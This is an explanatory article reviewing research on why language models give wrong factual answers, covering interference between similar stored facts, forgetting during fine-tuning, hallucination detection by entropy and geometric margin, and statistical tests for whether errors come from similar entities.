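If overlap causes the forgetting, learning about similar places should also disturb the hidden states of old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tracked the hidden state at the last token of each old place's name, in the 14th of the model's 28 layers. They defined drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between this state before fine-tuning and later. Drift rose to about 5% during the first pass through the data in every condition, probably because the model was adapting to the question format. It stayed there with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like places.

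The hidden states of the old places also moved relative to one another instead of all shifting together. On average they moved away from those of the new places, so the forgetting did not come from an old place such as Milan becoming more like a new one such as Bergadena.

Self-distillation, the penalty on departing from earlier output probabilities, prevented the extra drift and kept drift near 5% even for name-like places. The earlier probabilities came from a copy of the model that the researchers froze after briefly training it on facts it already stored.

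Restricting changes to the weights worked much less well than self-distillation. In the experiment with real facts, final accuracy on old facts was 91% with self-distillation, but between 80% and 83% with the best versions of four methods that restrict weight changes. A stricter version of one of them reached 87%, but the model learned only 44% of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues explain that a general limit on weight changes does not distinguish the changes that affect overlapping facts from those that don't, whereas self-distillation acts directly on the answers' scores.

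The penalty worked even when it covered only the 76 most probable tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. Forgetting was about 3 points, compared with about 10 points when the penalty covered 76 random tokens. The damage therefore seems to be in the relative scores of plausible answers, as we would expect from crosstalk. This result is less specific to crosstalk than the comparison of names, because preserving the old probabilities could also suppress a new guessing habit.

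### A rule for forgetting

In the linear associative memory, some of the changes that new facts make to an old question's scores help the correct answer and others hurt it, so thousands of them add up like a random walk. The model forgets the old fact if a wrong answer gains enough to overcome the margin, which leads Kaplan and colleagues to this rule:

```
probability of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

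S = number of new facts × average squared overlap with the old fact's key
```

Here *m* is the old fact's margin before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and *d* is the number of dimensions. The function *g* decreases as the ratio in the brackets grows, so a higher learning rate or a larger *S* increases the risk to a fact, while a larger margin or more dimensions reduce it.

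The typical disturbance to an old fact doubles when there are four times as many new facts, or when every new key overlaps twice as much with the old fact's key. By this rule, a million new facts do as much damage as 10,000 whose keys overlap ten times as much, so a million identifiers could do less harm than 10,000 name-like places if the places' keys overlap more than ten times as much.

Facts that a model answers correctly under only some prompts presumably have smaller margins, and accuracy on them did fall more. In the two larger models, it fell by 18 to 19 points, compared with 11 to 12 points for facts the models had always answered correctly.

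The derivation is heavily simplified. It keeps the keys fixed, although the drift measurements show that hidden states move. It also assumes that each new fact has its own answer, whereas the invented places shared a limited set of countries. Kaplan and colleagues use the rule only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much they cause.

Their experiments give strong evidence that overlap between keys can produce wrong answers, but only in a narrow setting. The test with invented places used one relation and one small model. Forgetting also occurred when they fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 ordinary instructions. Accuracy on old facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, or 1.7 points with self-distillation, although this test had only 229 questions. All of these errors arose from fine-tuning, and the largest effects required many new facts about similar entities. The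 same process may not explain why a model without such fine-tuning names Antwerp.

### Erased or out of reach

Kaplan and colleagues concede that the forgotten facts may only have become hard to reach, and one of their side results supports this. They fine-tuned their smallest model only on facts that it already stored firmly. Its accuracy on weakly stored facts, which it had never given as its top answer when they sorted the questions, fell from about 16% to 5%. The training included no new facts that could overwrite the weak ones, so the model had more likely lost access to them.

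Palit, Draye and colleagues found a clearer case in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 made-up people. For each attribute, the first group's answers came from one half of the possible values, and the second group's came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

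Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly returned as training continued, although no text about the first group reappeared, and then slowly declined. The facts that returned must have stayed in the weights while the model was failing to recall them.

The collapse happened because hometown questions are worded similarly whoever they are about, so their keys share a component. Every new answer lay in the second half, so training pushed the hidden states for all hometown questions towards that half. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this common shift from the answers' scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

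The shift later shrinks because of normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. A larger common shift leaves less of that length for the part that distinguishes one person from another. This helps early in fine-tuning, because the distinguishing parts for the new people still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, the shift weakens their effect, and training reverses it.

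In the linear memory's equations, the common shift would act like the guessing bonus *g*, which raises the scores of certain answers equally for every entity. A wrong answer can therefore outscore a stored fact without any crosstalk from a similar entity. For the chemist, fine-tuning on many people born in Antwerp might raise Antwerp's score on every birthplace question, including those about people with quite different names.

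The same thing happened in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned it on new facts and tested its recall of 422 facts that it had answered correctly beforehand. When the new facts gave invented people random attributes, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined. When the new facts paired real products with their manufacturers, recall never recovered. The type of product partly predicts the type of manufacturer, so the common shift kept helping the model learn the new facts, and training never reversed it.

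Removing the largest direction of change from each weight matrix largely undid the collapse for both kinds of new fact, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of the facts that the model failed to produce after learning about the products were therefore still stored.

The slow decline instead comes from changes specific to each old fact, and removing the common shift does not reverse it. Most of the forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment may have been of this kind, since the old places moved relative to one another. The experiment did not test whether removing a common shift would bring the facts back.

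### Wrong answers about entities never stored

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on facts it had never learned, about 16,000 made-up people who did not appear in training. At first the model spread its probability over the possible answers, as a model that stores nothing about individuals should. Soon after it began to recall facts about the people in its training data, it started giving specific wrong answers about the unseen people with too much confidence. This raised its loss on them above that of a model that stores nothing about individuals. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data.

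These errors involve facts that, by design, the model never stored. No grader had rewarded the model for guessing, so its overconfidence may be a side effect of learning to recall individual facts. For example, an unseen name might partly match the keys the model stored for people it had seen. Zucchet and colleagues do not establish which of those people influence such an answer.

In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) could check a model's wrong answers against everything they had taught it. They taught Qwen2.5-3B random five-digit codes for 1,600 entities, named E000000 to E001599. To do this they trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. They then compared cases where two answers competed with cases where no answer was stored.

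Some prompts included a different code for a stored entity, to create competition with the stored code. An adapter trained on 53 phrasings of the question recalled every code when the prompt contained no competing code. With a competing code present, the first digit of the answer matched the stored code about 77% of the time, and accuracy fell almost to chance by the fifth digit. The model thus failed to produce facts it had stored. But because the competing code came from the prompt and not from another stored fact, this is not crosstalk in the strict sense.

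To study missing knowledge, they asked about entities outside the 1,600. The model declined to give a code when it had no adapter, but invented one once an adapter was added.

The output probabilities were a poor guide to the cause of an error. Liang and colleagues measured their spread with entropy, which is 0 when one digit has all the probability and about 3.3 bits when all ten are equally likely. At the first digit, entropy averaged 0.00 bits for correct recall, 0.11 under competition and 0.38 for entities the model had never stored. About 13% of the invented codes had almost no entropy, so entropy could not distinguish them from correct recall.

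This may become a bigger problem as models grow. Among Qwen models answering trivia questions, the share of wrong answers that had an entropy below 0.1 rose from 0.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 21% at 14 billion, although the larger model made far fewer errors overall.

Roughly a third of the codes the model invented matched codes stored from the training data. That is 17 to 21 times more often than chance, because the stored codes make up only 1.8% of the 90,000 possible ones. When a model has never stored a fact, it can therefore still give an answer taken from other facts it has stored.

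Only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the most similar stored entity, meaning the one with the nearest hidden state. That is still far above the 1 in 1,600 expected if the matches were random, so some codes probably did come from a similar entity. For 9 of 100 unseen entities, the hidden state showed signs of moving towards a particular stored one, as when a question about E002050 led towards E001050. Liang and colleagues attribute most of the other matches to a general bias towards the codes in the training data. For instance, one adapter gave the code 95991 for two different unseen entities.

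If a model says that the chemist was born in Antwerp, finding another Belgian whose stored birthplace is Antwerp would not show that the model had also stored Ghent as the chemist's birthplace, or even that the answer came from that other Belgian.

### Distance to the nearest stored entity

Liang and colleagues propose a measure called geometric margin. For each stored entity, they take the model's final hidden state just before the first digit of the answer and average it over several phrasings of the question. The geometric margin of a new question is the distance from its hidden state to the nearest of these averages. A small geometric margin indicates that the entity is stored. This measure is unrelated to the margin between two answers' scores.

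After training on 53 phrasings, the average distance was 22 for correctly recalled entities, 102 under competition and 133 for unseen entities. Across 450 questions, geometric margin reached an AUROC of 0.993 and entropy reached 0.968. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The difference is larger in practice than these figures show. An entropy threshold strict enough to catch every answer about an unseen entity would also reject 99.5% of correct answers about stored ones. Geometric margin separated the two groups perfectly.

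Geometric margin was much less useful under competition. In 96% of those cases the nearest average belonged to the entity in question, and no measurement at the first digit had an AUROC above 0.75. So geometric margin can indicate that the model has stored something about the entity, but not whether it will produce it.

Geometric margin can also miss stored facts. Liang and colleagues trained other adapters on a single phrasing of the question. These recalled all 1,600 codes with that phrasing and none when the question was reworded, a clear case of cue mismatch. Even with the original phrasing, the hidden states of stored entities did not stand apart from those of unseen ones, and geometric margin separated the two hardly better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.65 for the basic adapters.

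On 196 ordinary factual questions, such as the capital of France, geometric margin reached an AUROC of 1.000 in the original model without an adapter, compared with 0.622 for entropy. But the test was easy because the researchers computed averages only for the 149 facts that the model had answered correctly. Each correct answer therefore had its own average nearby, and no wrong answer did. When they used averages from questions about capitals to judge answers about official languages, the AUROC fell to 0.171, far worse than chance. To apply the measure to the chemist, a researcher would first need a list of similar facts that the model is known to store, and even then a large distance would not prove that Ghent is missing.

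## Whether wrong answers belong to similar entities

Researchers can rarely check what a commercial model has stored, but they can look for signs of crosstalk in its wrong answers. If crosstalk causes an error, the wrong answer should belong to another stored fact, most likely one about a neighbour, meaning an entity whose key resembles that of the entity in the question. For example, if a model gives Antwerp as the chemist's birthplace, and a chemist with a similar name was born there, the error may come from crosstalk between the two facts, though the match does not prove it.

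However, a wrong answer can match a fact about a similar entity without crosstalk. Antwerp is a big city, so a model that wrongly guesses it as a Belgian scientist's birthplace will often match the birthplace of a similar scientist. Matches are evidence of crosstalk only if there are more of them than coincidence, common answers, guesses from the name and the entity's own alternative answers would produce.

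### Other reasons for a match

A wrong answer is most likely to match a neighbour's fact by chance when the relation has few possible answers. Suppose a researcher compares each wrong answer with the facts of five neighbours. With ten equally common answers, at least one neighbour will match by chance about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). With 1,000 equally common answers, this falls to 0.5%.

Some real answers are more common than others, and models often repeat a few of them. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked GPT-3.5 and other models for the birthplaces of about 13,000 basketball players. Only 13% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were distinct, so the average wrong city appeared seven or eight times. The wrong cities were also better known. The typical one had Wikipedia pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct city. For film directors, 79% of the wrong answers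 were distinct, and the typical wrong director was less well known than the right one. The bias towards common answers therefore has to be measured separately for each relation.

Part of this pull comes from attention heads that respond only to the relation. *Summing Up the Facts* identified heads in Pythia 2.8B that raise the scores of many cities whenever a prompt is about a country's capital, and the cities they boost most hardly change with the country.

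A wrong answer can be a common one and also belong to a similar entity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), a study of 22 models, describes a multiple-choice question on which DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. The two women were successive wives of Henry IV of France, so both fame and similarity favoured the wrong answer.

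A model can also make errors that look like confusion between similar entities by guessing from a person's name, without having stored anything about the person. In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 the names of researchers and asked it to choose each person's country from a list of 99. It was right 58.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when they merged the countries into 39 broader groups, so many of its errors were confusions between related countries. Some were unavoidable, since there are people called Andrey Ivanov in both Russia and Ukraine.

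Even correct answers may come from such guesses. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 questions that researchers often use to study recall and that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden.

Finally, the "wrong" answer may be true of the entity itself. If the chemist had been born in Berchem, which became part of Antwerp in 1983, Antwerp would be a defensible answer regardless of how many neighbours also came from there.

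### Errors in an overloaded network

Ravfogel and colleagues ruled out most of these alternatives by using made-up facts. Each of their 4,096 subjects had one answer for each of 16 relations. Within a relation, every subject had a different answer, assigned at random from the same pool of 4,096, so no answer was more common than another. The names carried no information, and every question had exactly one right answer. The only remaining alternative is coincidence, and its rate is easy to calculate.

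They trained one-layer transformers with too few dimensions to recall all 65,536 facts, and looked for three kinds of error:

- In a gating failure, the network gives the right subject's answer to another relation. This is within-entity crosstalk.
- In subject crowding, it gives the right relation's answer for one of the ten most similar subjects. This is between-entity crosstalk.
- In attribute crowding, it gives one of the ten answers whose vectors are most similar to that of the correct answer.

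A random wrong answer would be a gating failure 15 times in 4,095, or 0.37% of the time, and would fall into each kind of crowding 0.24% of the time. The observed rates were much higher:

| Network | Accuracy | Gating failures | Subject crowding | Attribute crowding | Median rank of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors, 24 dimensions | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 36 |
| Learned vectors, 32 dimensions | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 13 |
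| Learned vectors, 48 dimensions | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Frozen vectors, 128 dimensions | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 124 |
| Frozen vectors, 256 dimensions | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7 |

The percentages for the three kinds of error are shares of all errors, and the ranks also cover errors only. In the networks with learned vectors, the three kinds made up 84% to 89% of errors. Almost all of these were gating failures, in which the network identified the right subject but not the right one of that subject's 16 answers. With 48 dimensions, the network put 36% of its probability on the correct answer and 34% on the same subject's other answers.

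Only about 3% of the wrong answers belonged to similar subjects. That is more than ten times the chance rate, but checking only for such answers would have missed most of the interference.

Gating failures are probably less dominant in language models. In this network, any answer can go with any relation, but in real facts an occupation cannot be a birthplace. In a language model, the attention heads that respond to the relation should usually prevent irrelevant attributes such as occupation from being recalled. The chemist's birthplace would compete mainly with other cities from the chemist's life, such as the places of study, work and death.

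In the frozen networks, each subject kept its initial random vector, much like the random keys of associative-memory theory. At similar accuracy, these networks made far fewer gating failures, and subject crowding stayed close to chance. Random vectors have no very close neighbours, so any crosstalk comes from many subjects at once, and the wrong answer need not belong to any of the nearest ones. With 256 dimensions, about 60% of the errors fit none of the three kinds. Some of these may come from interference and others from facts the network never stored. The identity of the wrong answer does not distinguish the two, so a lack of neighbour matches is not evidence against crosstalk.

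### Medicaid limits from the wrong state

The most careful study of this kind on deployed models concerns Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each state sets its own income limits, which official tables give as percentages of the federal poverty level. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of these limits (pregnancy, infants and parents) in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, a total of 153 questions. Each model answered every question twice, without tools or written reasoning.

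The correct answers came from an official data book and matched an independent source in 101 of the 102 cases Feng compared. Accuracy was 48% to 68% for pregnancy and infants, but on the limits for parents it was only 21% for Claude and 28% for GPT.

Feng fixed the scoring rules before collecting the reported data. A wrong number counted as another state's value only if it failed several earlier checks:

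1. It was not the asked state's limit under the other reporting convention. States disregard a small amount of income, so the same limit can appear as 213% or 218%.
2. It was not the asked state's own limit in any edition of the data book from 2018 to 2024.
3. It was not one of three standard federal figures (100%, 133% and 138%).

The main count also required a model to give the same number both times. By this standard, GPT gave another state's value for 25 of the 153 questions and Claude for 10. For example, GPT gave New York's 405% as New Mexico's limit for infants. Claude answered one Indiana question with 218%, which is Kentucky's limit and matches no Indiana value from 2018 to 2025.

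The order of the checks matters a great deal. Claude gave 41% as Oklahoma's limit for parents. That is Iowa's current figure, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so the model may simply have recalled an old fact about the right state. The counts fall steadily as the list of the state's own values grows:

| Numbers treated as the asked state's own | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | 47 | 37 |
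| Also the other convention and three earlier editions | 32 | 16 |
| Also every edition from 2018 to 2024 (main count) | 25 | 10 |
| Also every other number in the state's data-book entries | 15 | 8 |

The gap between the models is uncertain. GPT repeated its answer on 93% of questions and Claude on 77%, so requiring identical answers removed more of Claude's substitutions. When Feng counted questions on which either answer was another state's value, the totals were 34 for GPT and 27 for Claude, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

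Among the repeated errors that matched neither the state's own values nor a federal figure, 25 of GPT's 40 and 10 of Claude's 21 equalled another state's limit. Some of these matches must be coincidences. Each type of limit has 30 to 36 distinct values across the country, and each value counts under both conventions, so up to 72 numbers would register as a match. Even an invented percentage in the usual range would often equal one of them.

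If a stored fact about one state leaks into the answer for another, values that a model recalls correctly for their own state should turn up in answers for other states more often than values it gets wrong. Feng also tested this prediction and found no significant effect in either model (p = 0.41 and 0.66). But the test could use only the 35 states with a value that no other state shares, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

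The results show that models sometimes repeat a specific wrong number that is true of another state. As Feng acknowledges, they do not show that the number came from the fact about that state. They also do not show that the other state was a close neighbour, because a match with any of the other 50 jurisdictions counted, or whether the model had stored the correct limit for Indiana.

### Merged citations

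Some errors seem to combine several records. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. References to highly cited papers were generally more accurate, as we would expect if frequent facts leave stronger traces.

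One exception, with 19,612 citations, was a paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in the journal *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 combined Goodfellow's author list and the 2020 journal with the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The first half of that title comes from the 2014 paper, and the second half is the subtitle of a 2013 survey on a different subject by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent. Bengio and Courville also co-wrote both papers on adversarial networks, so all three sources are closely related.

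Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, an associative memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into a blend that matches none of them. Niimi calls the comparison a "conceptual analogy", not proof of a mechanism. This caution is justified because the example is a single case noticed after the fact, and so many papers have been published that pieces of almost any plausible title will appear in some of them.

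The wrong years in these references may look like memory errors but have another cause. In the four faulty references that Niimi prints in detail, GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. Niimi attributes wrong years to a general estimate of when a topic was active. But the prompt asked for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the example year, so the model may have copied that year.

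### Correcting for chance

Shuffling the wrong answers among the entities gives a better estimate of chance. Suppose a model names the wrong city as the birthplace of 200 people, all born in Ghent. Before looking at the answers, the tester lists five neighbours for each person. A wrong answer counts as a match if at least one of the five was born in that city. Suppose 83 of the errors, or 42%, are matches.

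If the model guessed evenly among 100 cities, five neighbours could produce a match at most 5% of the time, or about 10 times in 200. Compared with that, 83 looks overwhelming. But the model doesn't guess evenly. Suppose that it only ever names four cities:

| City | Wrong answers naming it | People with a neighbour born there | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp | 80 | 90 | 80 × 90 / 200 = 36 |
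| Brussels | 60 | 70 | 60 × 70 / 200 = 21 |
| Liège | 40 | 30 | 40 × 30 / 200 = 6 |
| Bruges | 20 | 20 | 20 × 20 / 200 = 2 |
| Total | 200 | | 65 |

Randomly shuffling the same 200 answers among the questions would therefore produce 65 matches on average. Repeating the shuffle thousands of times shows how much the count varies. If the cities are spread independently over the lists of neighbours, about 95% of shuffles give between 55 and 75 matches. The observed 83 matches are more than chance would usually produce, but only 18 above the average.

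Errors with other causes match about 65 times in 200 anyway, so we estimate that roughly (83 − 65) / (200 − 65), or 13%, of the errors came from neighbours. Without this correction, the figure was 42%.

The shuffle preserves how often the model names each city, so it removes the effect of common answers. It does not remove the effect of guessing from a person's name. People with Flemish surnames tend to have Flemish neighbours, so if a model guesses Flemish cities for them, its wrong answers will match their neighbours' cities more often than shuffled answers do, even without crosstalk from a particular person. A researcher can reduce this problem by shuffling only within groups, such as Flemish chemists of the same generation. The groups have to be narrow enough that name and profession no longer help to predict the city, but large enough that there are still different answers to shuffle.

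The example used only people born in Ghent because, in a mixed sample, shuffling could give someone a correct answer. An Antwerp-born chemist might receive "Antwerp", which could never be one of that chemist's errors. Such shuffles have to be excluded, or they will usually make chance matches look too common, since neighbours often share a birthplace.

This correction would not work on Feng's counts as they stand. A number that matches some other state's limit will usually still match one after being shuffled to a different state, so the shuffled count would be nearly the same as the real one. The researcher would first have to choose a few similar states for each state, such as those with similar policies or internal representations, and count only matches with those.

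Swapping answers between entities within a relation is also a useful check on automated grading. *Beyond Questions* (2026) gave its grader 3,065 facts with another entity's answer, and the grader accepted only 2.2% of them. A grader that accepted many more would be too lenient to tell a similar entity's answer from the correct one.

### Predicting which neighbour intrudes

Even a corrected excess of matches could still reflect unnoticed guesses. A more demanding test is to measure similarity and predict which neighbour's answer will appear before asking the questions. If the linear memory is a good guide, the wrong answer should be a fact that the model stores firmly about an entity with a similar key, and answers from slightly less similar entities should appear less often.

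Some existing results come close to this. Kaplan and colleagues measured overlap before fine-tuning, and it correctly ranked the sets of invented places by how much forgetting each would cause. Their account also implies that the model should reassign an old place to the country of the new places most similar to it, not just to any wrong country.

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted failures on questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They used only questions for which the model knew both parts. They recorded the hidden state for each part separately, subtracted the average for prompts of the same type, and measured how much the two states overlapped. In all three models they tested, accuracy was lower when the overlap was greater. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation across groups of questions was −0.86. They made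 these predictions without running the combined questions, so the measure could not have picked up signs of the error itself. The measure predicts whether the model will fail, but not which wrong answer it will give.

A forced choice between two similar entities can't show whether a model's wrong answers tend to belong to similar entities, because the test offers no other wrong answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked models to choose between the two. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, and models often erred on questions where they knew the relevant facts when asked about them separately.

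For open questions about birthplaces, a full test could go as follows:

1. Record each person's hidden state at the end of the name, in a prompt that doesn't ask about birthplaces. Subtract the average for similar people, because a large shared component can hide the differences between them.
2. Find other people whose birthplaces the model gives correctly under several phrasings. Only stored facts can intrude.
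3. For each target person, choose one of these people with a similar hidden state and one with a less similar state. Match the pair on fame, profession and type of name. Their birthplaces should be cities that the model names equally often in its wrong answers about other people.
4. Write down the prediction, ask about the targets, and compare how often each of the two cities appears as a wrong answer.

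Without crosstalk from the similar person, the two cities should appear about equally often. Suppose 50 wrong answers name one of the two cities, and 35 of those name the similar person's city. If both cities were equally likely, 35 or more would name the similar person's city about 3 times in 1,000.

Ravfogel and colleagues identified each subject's neighbours in the trained network that made the errors. This works for describing the errors, but it doesn't show whether the similarity caused the confusion or whether both resulted from the same failure to learn. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring similarity before the model learned the competing facts.

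A second model can serve as a further control. If crosstalk causes the errors, each model's errors should follow how similar the entities are in its own representations. If the second model's similarities predict the first model's errors just as well, the cause is more likely to be something available to both models, such as the spelling of the names.

A successful prediction would explain where Antwerp came from, but not whether the model had also stored Ghent. A model can take an answer from a similar entity even when it has no correct one to recall, as happened with the codes that models produced for unseen entities.

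## Repeated sampling and paraphrased questions

The simplest way to look for a stored answer behind a wrong one is to ask again. If a model gives Antwerp as the chemist's birthplace, a researcher can repeat the question and measure three things:

- how often the same prompt leads to the same answer
- how often different wordings of the question lead to the same answer
- whether Ghent ever appears

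A model's answers can agree across repeated samples of one question but differ between paraphrases. For example, a model might always answer Antwerp to "Where was the chemist born?" and always answer Ghent, the correct city, to "What is the chemist's birthplace?", which would suggest a cue mismatch. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a researcher can measure it without knowing the right answer. Only the appearance of Ghent bears directly on whether the weights store the correct birthplace.

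### Semantic entropy

Measuring agreement takes some care, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. In its simplest version, semantic entropy depends only on the share of samples in each group, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on:

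```
semantic entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)
```

Suppose that six of eight samples name Antwerp, each in different words, while one names Ghent and one names Brussels. The shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so the semantic entropy is

```
0.75 × 0.415 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3  ≈  1.06 bits
```

If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 3 bits, the maximum for eight samples. If all eight samples named Antwerp, it would be 0. It would still be 1.06 if the one sample that named Ghent had named Liège instead, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right.

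Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples per question from models in the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. They call errors that change with the random seed "confabulations" and attribute them to a lack of knowledge. In their example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The model may not know the answer and be guessing between the two variants, but it may also have stored the right one weakly.

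### Why agreement is ambiguous

Crosstalk comes from fixed weights, so it favours the same competitor in every sample. Rewording the question may not change which competitor that is, because a hidden state in a standard language model depends only on the text up to its position. If two prompts both begin with the chemist's name, the hidden state at the end of the name is the same in both, and so is its overlap with other people's keys.

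A model that has stored nothing about the chemist can answer just as consistently if it defaults to one guess, as GPT-3.5 did for the birthplaces of basketball players. A model can also repeat a misconception that was common in its training text.

In the worked example from associative-memory theory, Antwerp has a probability of 73% if the model stores a weak trace of Ghent and 80% if it doesn't. The chance that all eight samples name Antwerp is about 8% with the trace and 17% without it. The entropies of the two distributions are also close, at 2.3 and 2.0 bits, so neither measure could show whether an individual error came from interference or missing knowledge.

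Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors in which a model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers were all the same wrong answer. On these "self-consistent" errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, about chance or worse, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. This gap is largely expected, because semantic entropy measures how much the samples vary in meaning and these errors were chosen for not varying. More surprisingly, self-consistent errors on science questions did not become rarer in larger models, although other errors did.

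Tan and colleagues don't settle what causes self-consistent errors, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. Misconceptions shared by all models cannot explain most of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Chance overlaps between keys would produce such differences between models, but Llama is also five times larger and may have known more of the answers.

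Agreement across rewordings is no more reliable as a sign that an answer is correct. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that 5.2% of 23,170 observations were highly consistent across altered versions of a question, yet wrong. Among these consistent errors on paraphrased questions, 68.5% had the same wrong answer in all three versions.

### The chance of seeing Ghent

Whether Ghent ever appears is much more informative. In the worked example, a weak trace gives Ghent a probability of 9.8% in each sample, compared with 0.2% if the model never stored it. The chance that at least one of eight samples names Ghent is then

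```
weak trace:  1 − (1 − 0.098)⁸  ≈  56%
no trace:    1 − (1 − 0.002)⁸  ≈  1.6%
```

If Ghent appears, the evidence favours a trace by about 35 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours no trace by only a little over 2 to 1, because Ghent would fail to appear 44% of the time even with a weak trace.

These figures assume a temperature of 1. Sampling divides every score by the temperature before softmax, so a lower temperature favours the leading answer. At 0.5, which several of these studies use, Ghent's probability falls from 9.8% to 1.8%, and its chance of appearing at least once in eight samples falls from 56% to 14%. The greedy answer and 15 samples would all be Antwerp about 75% of the time. Tan and colleagues' test would then usually class the error as self-consistent, although the model had stored Ghent.

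Guessing can produce the same correct answers as a stored trace of the fact. If a model tends to name large cities and gives Ghent a probability of about 10% for every Belgian, Ghent would appear at least once in about 56% of eight-sample tests. The test therefore needs a control that measures how often guessing alone reaches the right answer.

To estimate that rate, a researcher can ask the same question, with the same number of samples, about similar Belgians who were born elsewhere and whose birthplaces the model also gets wrong. If the model had firmly stored their birthplaces, it would rarely answer Ghent, and the guess rate would look too low.

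Suppose Ghent appears in the sampled answers for 50 of 100 little-known Belgians who were born there, and for 30 of 100 similar Belgians who were not. This suggests that a trace produced the correct answer for roughly (50 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 29%, of the people born in Ghent. Others may have traces that never surfaced. The researcher still cannot tell whether a correct answer about any one person came from recall or luck.

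### SLiCK: grading facts by repeated prompting

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) based a grading scheme called SLiCK on repeated questioning. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each question using ten prompts, each with a different random set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, for 170 answers per question.

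| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sample is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

The categories predict later performance well. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on a natural mix of other questions, the best version answered 98% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, 68% of MaybeKnown, 14% of WeaklyKnown and 2% of Unknown. Accuracy on Unknown questions never exceeded 3.2% across all the single-category and mixed training sets they compared. When they used fewer than ten prompts to sort the questions, the Unknown category included more questions that the model could later answer.

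Gekhman and colleagues assume that a model which sometimes gives the right answer "must have some association with the relevant fact". One of their examples shows how guessing could make this assumption false. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model gave greedy answers that included film director and actor, and sampled answers that included musician and journalist. Journalist is correct, so the fact counts as WeaklyKnown, but a model that guessed common media jobs could easily have given the same answer. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, there is an 80% chance that at least one of 160 independent samples will be right.

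SLiCK can also miss stored facts. Its ten prompts vary the worked examples but not the wording of the question, so a fact that the model recalls only under a different wording can be labeled Unknown.

Later studies have simplified the scheme. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses three categories and counts a fact as MaybeKnown if the model sometimes answers correctly. Kaplan and colleagues kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts for their main fine-tuning experiments. Leaving out the categories in between gives cleaner groups but removes many of the facts most relevant to interference. If Ghent had the same 1.8% chance in every sample, SLiCK would class the chemist's birthplace as WeaklyKnown about 95% of the time.

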